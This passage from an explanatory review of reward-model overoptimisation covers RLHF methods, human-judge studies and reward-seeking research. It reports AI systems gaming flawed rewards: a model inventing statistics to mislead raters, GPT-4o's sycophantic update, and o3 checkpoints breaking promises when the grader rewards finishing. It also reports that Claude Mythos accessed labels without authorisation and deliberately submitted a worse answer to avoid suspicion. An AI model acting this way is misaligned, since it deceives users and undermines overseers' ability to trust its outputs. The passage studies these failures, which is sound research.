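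PET did better on a second task, continuing film reviews in a positive tone. One model both labelled the training comparisons and scored the results, so its score was the true reward by construction. PPO with PET scored 98.3, compared with 91.8 for ordinary PPO with a KL penalty and 95.0 for DPO.

Xu and colleagues conclude that a large KL divergence need not mean exploitation, and that KL penalties can rule out good policies. The policy at 114 nats supports this conclusion, which also fits the earlier point that harmless changes in wording can add a lot of divergence. But the table includes only finished policies, so quality may have peaked earlier in training and begun to fall.

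Xu and colleagues prove a guarantee for PET with best-of-n, but not with PPO. They show that best-of-n with a pessimistic reward model does about as well as best-of-n with any other reward model, provided that the comparisons cover the better policy's answers and that the reward model could represent the true reward. The adversary in their experiments typically selected from 64 answers, a divergence of at most 3.2 nats, so PPO's good result at 114 nats is encouraging but not guaranteed by the theory.

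RAFT would be a similar test of PET. RAFT's first round samples from the starting model, as PET's adversary does, but each later round samples from a policy the reward model has never been trained against. Developers could repeat PET before every round, though Xu and colleagues did not try this.

### Retraining on fresh comparisons

PET can lower unsupported scores, but it doesn't measure what people think of the answers that received those scores. Developers can find out by collecting new comparisons of the tuned policy's answers, and can then train a new reward model on those comparisons.

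The three-answer example shows why this should work. A thousand comparisons between the starting model's answers would include only about two exploits. After optimisation equivalent to best-of-100, exploits make up 9.5% of answers, so a thousand new comparisons would include about 190, enough to correct the error. An exploit that occurs once in a million answers would still be too rare to correct, and could spread in the next round.

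In the formula of Gao and colleagues, k rounds of retraining add βd log k to the gold reward over a total distance d. This assumes that α and β stay constant and that the distances covered in each round add up, as they might if each round continued from the last policy. The benefit comes entirely from the β term, so retraining would not reduce the loss from ordinary noise, which Gao and colleagues associate with α.

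Wolf and colleagues did not fit this formula, but their four-round experiment casts doubt on its assumptions. They compared three ways to start each new round of PPO: going back to the starting model, continuing from the last policy, and averaging the weights the last policy had at the start and end of its round.

Going back to the starting model was the most reliable approach. In the first round, gold reward collapsed beyond a divergence of about 200 nats and became negative. By the fourth, it stayed positive even at high divergence. The improvement held even when the researchers kept the number of comparisons constant, so it did not come only from having more data. The advantage of also keeping all the old comparisons was clearest between 50 and 200 nats.

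When training continued from the last policy, which is closest to the 2022 assumption, the policies overoptimised again in the second round and did not recover. Their average gold reward stayed at or below zero in the third and fourth rounds, partly because their answers had become less varied. Averaging the weights steadily improved average results but could not rescue the worst runs.

The experiment therefore supports retraining but gives little support to the log k formula. The distances from each round cannot be summed if the policy returns to the starting model each time, and the constants probably change as the reward model improves. Retraining also did not remove the decline. In every round, the proxy's scores diverged from the gold model's again once the policy had moved far enough.

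This matters for RAFT, which always continues from its last policy. Retraining the reward model between rounds might not undo behaviour the policy has already learned. Restarting from the original model would be safer, but it would lose the gains that build up from round to round and make repeated filtering effective. Wolf and colleagues tested only PPO, so it is unknown how a policy trained by filtering would recover.

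### Whether benchmark accuracy predicts resistance to optimisation

Developers usually choose a reward model by comparing candidates' accuracy on held-out pairs of answers, from their own data or from a public benchmark such as RewardBench. This is a good test of how well a reward model judges ordinary answers, but it can be a poor guide to what happens under optimisation.

Choosing the more accurate of two reward models can mean choosing the one that lowers true reward under strong selection, as two earlier examples show. In the three-answer example, the reward model ranks 99.4% of pairs correctly, yet true reward falls to 0.37 under best-of-1,000. In the other example, the reward model's scores equal true quality plus independent, normally distributed noise with the same variance as true quality. That model ranks only 75% of pairs correctly, but stronger selection never lowers the true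 reward.

Reward models with similar accuracy can also differ greatly in safety. In the three-answer example, lowering the exploits' score from 1.2 to 0.9 prevents the decline but raises accuracy only from 99.4% to 99.5%. On a benchmark of 1,000 random pairs that differ in quality, we should expect the two versions to rank about one pair differently.

Eisenstein and colleagues found something similar in real reward models. Accuracy on held-out summary pairs hardly varied among the 25 models of each size, with a standard deviation below one percentage point. Yet in best-of-16, two models from different pretraining seeds ranked different answers first more than half the time. When one model selected the answers, models from other pretraining seeds scored them much lower than it did, and the gap grew with the number of candidates.

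Accuracy is still of some use. In the same experiments, average accuracy on summaries rose from 65.8% for the smallest reward models to 71.4% for the largest, and pretraining ensembles of the larger models showed less overoptimisation. A difference of several points between models of the same family may well indicate a real difference in robustness, but it is much harder to draw conclusions from a difference of half a point, or when the models make different kinds of error.

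A more relevant test is to examine the answers that optimisation would favour. Monteiro Paes and colleagues show how to do this without training a policy. For the exact optimum under a KL penalty, the change in average true reward is

Cov( r*, exp(r/β) / E[exp(r/β)] ),

where r* is the true reward, r is the proxy reward, and both the covariance and the average E are taken over the starting model's answers. Developers can therefore score one set of answers with a trusted judge and with each candidate reward model, then estimate how much each candidate would help or harm at different values of β.

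In the three-answer example, the formula gives a gain of 0.19 at β = 0.05 and a loss of 0.59 at β = 0.02, which could not be predicted from the 99.4% accuracy alone. Like HedgeTune's calibration, though, the test depends on finding the exploits. Monteiro Paes and colleagues typically needed fewer than 1,000 answers per prompt for stable estimates of proxy reward, and more when β was small. But a sample of 1,000 answers has a 37% chance of missing an exploit that occurs once in a thousand answers. The estimate also applies only to a single optimisation from the starting model, so it cannot be used to certify a reward model for many rounds of RAFT.

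### Optimising for regret under uncertain rewards

Even if no test can rule out errors in a reward model, developers can design the optimisation to allow for them. Distributionally robust optimisation (DRO) considers a range of plausible rewards around the model's scores and chooses the policy with the best worst-case result across that range. *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Wang, Liu and Blanchet, 2026) argues that this is too cautious. Its alternative, DRRO, minimises the worst-case regret, where regret is the gap between the chosen policy's result and that of the best policy under the same plausible reward.

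Suppose three answers score 2, 1.5 and 0, and the true scores may differ from these by a total of 1 point. Ordinary optimisation gives the first answer all the probability. DRO splits the probability equally between the first two. DRRO gives 75% to the first and 25% to the second. DRRO hedges less because a change in scores matters only if it makes another policy better than the chosen one.

Wang and colleagues prove that DRRO's true reward is at least as high as DRO's if the reward model ranks all the answers correctly. This guarantee doesn't cover exploits, which are mistakes in the ranking. If the top answer in this example were an exploit, DRRO would return it 75% of the time and DRO 50% of the time.

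For language models, Wang and colleagues add a bonus to the scores that GRPO uses. The bonus favours high-scoring answers that the policy seldom gives, which discourages the policy from concentrating on one answer. In the full version, the allowance for error grows as the policy moves away from the starting model. They tested the method on a 0.5-billion-parameter policy, with a proxy that agreed with the gold model on 85.7% of pairs. The table shows each method's highest gold reward, averaged over five runs, and the KL divergence at that point.

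| Method | Peak gold reward | KL at the peak (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| DRRO, full version | 1.43 | 32 |
| GRPO | 1.27 | 39 |
| PPO | 1.20 | 27 |
| Uncertainty-weighted ensemble | 1.00 | 36 |
| Mean ensemble | 0.94 | 33 |
| DRO | 0.79 | 33 |

DRRO's peak was 13% higher than GRPO's and came at a lower proxy reward, so the gain did not come from exploiting the proxy harder. A simpler version with a cruder bonus reached only 1.17, below ordinary PPO. Wang and colleagues tuned the full version's several settings using a stronger reward model's scores on validation prompts, so developers would need a similarly trusted judge to repeat the result. DRRO also did not eliminate the decline, since Wang and colleagues report that all the methods can deteriorate once the policy has moved too far.

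Wang and colleagues compared the highest gold reward during training, while Coste and colleagues compared the gold reward after a fixed amount of training. This difference may explain why ensembles did poorly in the first paper but not in the second. An ensemble can have a lower peak and still have a higher gold reward at the end if its later fall is smaller. Ensembles may therefore suit developers who cannot tell when to stop training, while DRRO looks better for those who can.

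DRRO's bonus changes as the policy's probabilities change, so it has no direct use in a single best-of-n selection, where the policy stays fixed. RAFT could add the bonus before ranking its answers, but it uses the order of the scores and not their size, so the bonus would matter only when it changed which answer came first.

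## Whether the decline appears with human judges and deployed models

The comparison between DRRO and ensembles, like most of the experiments so far, used a gold reward model in place of people. Only human ratings and evidence from deployed models can show whether people would also judge the answers worse.

### Summaries rated by people

Human judges noticed a decline in an experiment OpenAI ran two years before the gold-model study. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) trained a reward model on people's choices between summaries of Reddit posts. They then ran PPO with KL penalties of different strengths to produce policies ranging from lightly to heavily optimised. Labellers compared each policy's summaries with those written by the original posters.

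Light optimisation improved the summaries. With further optimisation, labellers liked them less than the reward model predicted, and eventually predicted and actual preference became negatively correlated. One policy was 250 nats from the starting model, while the decline in such tasks usually begins at around 10.

The rise and fall therefore does not depend on a gold model. The labellers also judged the task well, agreeing with the researchers on 77% of comparisons, about as often as the researchers agreed with one another (73%). The experiment is a weaker test of the 2022 formulas, because human ratings of separate finished policies can show a peak but can't easily distinguish a logarithmic curve from a quadratic one.

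Stiennon and colleagues also had people judge summaries selected by best-of-n. Quality peaked later and at a much higher level with any of the reward models than with ROUGE, an automatic measure of word overlap with a reference summary. This matches the gold-model experiments, where a better proxy also gave a later and higher peak.

With moderate optimisation, labellers preferred the summaries of a 1.3-billion-parameter policy to human-written ones 61% of the time, compared with 43% for a model ten times as large that had only learned to imitate human-written summaries. Part of such gains came from longer summaries, and the reward model overvalued length. When people improved a summary by making it shorter, the larger reward model scored the improved version higher 62.6% of the time, while human judges preferred it 76.4% of the time.

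For filtering methods, the closest evidence from human judges is the mild decline in the ReST translation study, which had too few stages to trace a curve.

*Lecture 9* of Lambert's course on RLHF describes how Anthropic checked for overoptimisation without needing human judges to score the policy. Researchers split their human comparisons in half and trained a 52-billion-parameter preference model on each half. They then optimised a policy against one model and scored it with both. A gap between the two scores reveals errors that depend on which comparisons a model was trained on, but not mistakes that annotators make consistently, because both halves of the data contain them.

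### Answers that convince people without being right

A labeller can check a short summary against a short post, but may approve wrong answers on harder tasks. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) measured this gap between approval and quality on two tasks where they could check answers independently.

In the first task, a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model read a passage of about 5,000 tokens, chose between two answers to a question and argued for its choice. Wen and colleagues tuned it with PPO against two reward models. One was trained on people's judgements of such arguments, and the other on votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare answers from two unnamed models.

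In the second task, a 7-billion-parameter coding model wrote programs. There were too few human judgements to train a reward model, so Wen and colleagues designed a reward that imitated how people check programs. Their raters typically wrote two or three simple tests, so a program earned the reward if it passed the two easiest tests for its problem. The reward correlated at 0.59 with the raters' verdicts, close to the 0.63 correlation between raters.

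Thirty-five people judged the answers, with three minutes for each, and ten students judged the programs, with ten minutes for each. They did not know whether an output came from the model before or after tuning, and they earned more for correct judgements. The table compares their judgements before and after tuning.

| Reward used in tuning | Rise in approval | Raters' error rate | Share of wrong outputs that raters approved |
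|---|---|---|---|
| Judgements of arguments | 6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Chatbot Arena votes | 9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Two easy tests | 14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Correctness barely changed in any of the three settings. In the first, raters ended up wrong more often than chance. Raters used the full three minutes for answers both before and after tuning, and spent slightly longer on the tuned model's programs, so they were not trying less hard.

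The flawed rewards were probably responsible, because when Wen and colleagues used actual correctness as the reward, the models became more accurate and their wrong answers misled people far less often.

The tuned models' errors were harder to spot. The question-answering model supported its choices with invented statistics and more consistent arguments. Raters found the coding model's tangled programs hard to read, so they relied on tests. One incorrect program passed every test its rater wrote but only 26.8% of the full set. The untuned model's program passed 58.3% of the full set but often failed the rater's first test.

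These results show that human ratings can miss overoptimisation. They do not show true quality rising and then falling, because Wen and colleagues compared each model only before and after tuning, and correctness stayed roughly level. A plot of approval against KL divergence would have made the tuning look successful, and might have done so even if correctness had fallen slightly. The decline that Stiennon and colleagues found may likewise have started before their labellers could see it.

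Experts with more time would probably make fewer mistakes, since three minutes is not long enough to read 5,000 tokens carefully. But much of the feedback developers collect comes from users who spend even less time on an answer.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

Feedback of this kind contributed to a well-known failure of a deployed model. On 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, a model in ChatGPT. The updated model flattered users, endorsed their doubts and encouraged impulsive decisions. Lambert reproduces an exchange in which a user claimed to feel like both a god and a prophet, and the model replied, "That's incredibly powerful." OpenAI began withdrawing the update on 28 April.

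OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the company tunes its models by reinforcement learning with several weighted reward signals. The update combined a new signal, based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT, with changes to memory and newer data. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened its primary reward signal, which had limited flattery. It also believes that user feedback can favour agreeable answers.

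Before release, offline evaluations looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no release check for flattery and decided to trust the users' response.

That response was not an independent check, because OpenAI's user tests look at thumbs-up and thumbs-down feedback, among other measures, and so shared a bias with the new reward. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI said it had "focused too much on short-term feedback". As in Wen and colleagues' experiments, people approved of answers that were worse than they seemed.

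OpenAI's explanation describes a flawed proxy reward, but it does not establish overoptimisation, because OpenAI changed the reward. Suppose a frank answer scores 1.0 on the primary signal and 0.2 on user feedback, and a flattering one scores 0.4 and 1.0. If the primary signal has 80% of the weight, the frank answer scores higher overall, 0.84 to 0.52. If it has 40%, the flattering answer scores higher, 0.76 to 0.52. Even light optimisation against the second weighting would favour flattery, and quality might not improve even at first.

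Lambert treats the incident as overoptimisation. His intuition is that reinforcement learning always raises whichever objective is easiest to raise, so the feedback signal overpowered the others. If so, the length of training may have mattered as well as the weight given to each signal. OpenAI could test this by rating checkpoints from the same run. If quality rose and then fell, that would point to overoptimisation, while flattery that increased from the start would point to the choice of weights. OpenAI's account includes no such measurements, and OpenAI calls its explanation an "early assessment".

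The practical lesson is the same whichever explanation is right. OpenAI added tests for flattery to its release process and committed to holding back a model that behaves badly, even if it does well in user tests.

Meta's Llama 4 launch, also in April 2025, is a second example of tuning for quick human approval. According to Lambert, Meta reached second place on Chatbot Arena with an experimental version that gave long, enthusiastic answers full of emoji. The public version later ranked far lower. The drop shows how much style can affect votes, but it does not show that tuning for votes made the experimental version worse at anything else, because the two versions were different models.

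### Language-model judges and written rubrics

Developers can also have a language model judge the answers directly, sometimes with a rubric (a written list of criteria for a good answer). *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) argues that this moves the problem elsewhere, because the policy then optimises another model's approximation of human values, including that model's blind spots.

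Two experiments from 2026 support this argument. In the story-writing tests of Raychev and colleagues, another model's ratings of the largest policy's stories fell even though the judge reasoned before giving its verdict. In Wahi's production system, a revised prompt raised the judge's scores without making defect detection more precise. This second experiment used a more independent measure of quality, but it found only a false gain, with no fall in quality.

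Lambert reports a similar pattern in public benchmarks. Tuning on preferences reliably raises scores on chat benchmarks that use a language model as the judge, but Chatbot Arena results and everyday performance do not improve in proportion. In 2024, for example, researchers reported that a 7-billion-parameter model had beaten GPT-4 on one such benchmark, AlpacaEval, but the result did not hold up in practice. AlpacaEval later added a correction for response length. The developers of Olmo 3, an open model, released a version that was better at mathematics, code and reasoning rather than one that maximised the judge's scores.

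A rubric differs from an ordinary reward model because many answers can get the same top score. Suppose a rubric has five yes-or-no criteria, and the starting model writes three kinds of answer:

- 80% are ordinary, with a true reward of 0.5, and meet three criteria.
- 19% are good, with a true reward of 1.
- 1% are empty, with a true reward of 0, but mention something relevant to every criterion, and the judge passes them on all five.

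The effect of best-of-n depends on whether good answers also meet all five criteria. If they do, they tie with the empty answers, and in the table, best-of-n is assumed to pick at random among ties.

| Criteria that good answers meet | True reward at n = 1 | n = 10 | n = 100 | As n grows without limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five | 0.59 | 0.90 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| Four | 0.59 | 0.85 | 0.37 | 0 |

In the first row, the rubric gives good and empty answers the same score, so selection keeps them in their original proportion of 19 to 1 and true reward levels off. In the second row, good answers fail one criterion, which is enough to rank the empty answers above them, and true reward eventually falls to zero. Adding criteria to a rubric can therefore make it less safe if good answers often fail the new ones. Developers can test for this by checking whether answers that experts consider excellent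 get full marks.

The two easy tests that Wen and colleagues used as a reward worked like a rubric with two criteria. Every correct program passed both, but many incorrect ones did too, so the reward did not favour correct programs over these incorrect ones. This fits Wen and colleagues' finding that correctness hardly changed.

### Policies that take account of their grader

In all these cases, optimisation could find exploits by trial and error. Gao and colleagues warned in 2022 that their scaling laws might fail if more capable policies manipulated the reward model on purpose, a problem called adversarial Goodhart.

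Trial and error seldom finds an exploit that the starting model produces once in a million answers, but a policy that can infer what its grader rewards might produce such an exploit on its first attempt. Results from early in a training run would then be a poor guide to later ones.

Researchers call a model reward-seeking if it acts on its beliefs about what the grader rewards. A model can be reward-seeking without hacking the reward. Meinke (2026), in *Alex Meinke's Shortform*, gives the example of a model that could cheat on a programming task but decides not to because a grader would probably notice.

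Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, tested for reward-seeking by changing what models believed. Simply telling a model in the prompt what the grader wants is unreliable, because the model may suspect a test. Højmark and colleagues instead made two copies of the same model and trained each on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles and company memos. One copy learned that the grader prefers a certain coding style while users prefer the opposite. The other copy learned the reverse. The measure is

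grader gap = rate of the style when the grader prefers it − rate of the style when users prefer it.

A positive gap means that the model tends to follow the grader's preference over the users'. Setting the two preferences against each other matters because a model that learned only about the grader might treat the grader's preference as the users' own.

Højmark and colleagues applied the method to checkpoints from a reinforcement learning run of OpenAI's reasoning model o3, which had received no safety training. Averaged over 14 sets of coding tasks, the gap in the grader's favour tended to grow during training, though the trend varied between tasks. Comparisons that did not involve the grader changed relatively little.

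They then replaced coding style with honesty. The model had to promise a supervisor that it would not use a restricted tool, and could finish its task only by breaking the promise. In one copy, the documents described a grader that rewards finishing the task and OpenAI leaders who want honesty. In the other, they described a grader that rewards honesty and OpenAI leaders who want the task finished.

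| Checkpoint | Broke the promise when the grader rewards finishing | Broke it when the grader rewards honesty | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The late checkpoint already broke the promise at close to the 87% rate before it saw any of the documents. The notable result is therefore the drop to 9% when the model believed that the grader rewarded honesty. In a shorter account of the study, *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026), Højmark and colleagues report the same effect in a second test, which tempted the model to falsify records.

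The method also gave sensible results on models with known aims. Højmark and colleagues trained three copies of an open model, one each to please the grader, users and OpenAI's leaders, and on short programming tasks each copy favoured the party it had been trained to please. But the documents may have had side effects, since both versions of them cut the early checkpoint's rate of broken promises well below its usual level, probably by drawing attention to honesty in general.

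Reward-seeking could weaken some of the safeguards described in earlier sections. Højmark and colleagues cite a report by Anthropic that its model Claude Mythos gained unauthorised access to the correct labels for a task, then deliberately submitted a worse solution because a perfect score "would look suspicious if anyone checks". One of the main arguments for filtering is that people can read the highest-scoring answers, but this check works less well if a policy avoids producing answers that look suspicious.

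It is unclear how common the effect is. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026), a LessWrong post from December, repeated the experiment with Olmo 3, whose developers had published checkpoints from before and after reinforcement learning, and did not find the effect. Olmo 3 and o3 differ in many ways, including their developers and training data, so a single failed replication cannot show which difference matters. It does not refute the o3 result, but it suggests that reinforcement learning does not always make a model reward-seeking. Olmo's developer, Ai2, has also released separate series of checkpoints for mathematics, code, instruction following and general chat, so researchers could test whether the kind of training matters.

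Both studies offer only indirect evidence about learned preference models. vigji describes the training in both as reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which a program can check the result. Olmo's training may be a partial exception, since *OLMo 3 Think*, a set of study notes on one version of the model, also lists rewards from a language-model judge. Coding tasks often give clear clues about what the grader checks, such as visible tests, whereas a preference model's score is harder to predict. Højmark and colleagues suggest that a chat model tuned on human preferences might be most aware of its grader in ordinary conversation, which their coding tests did not cover.
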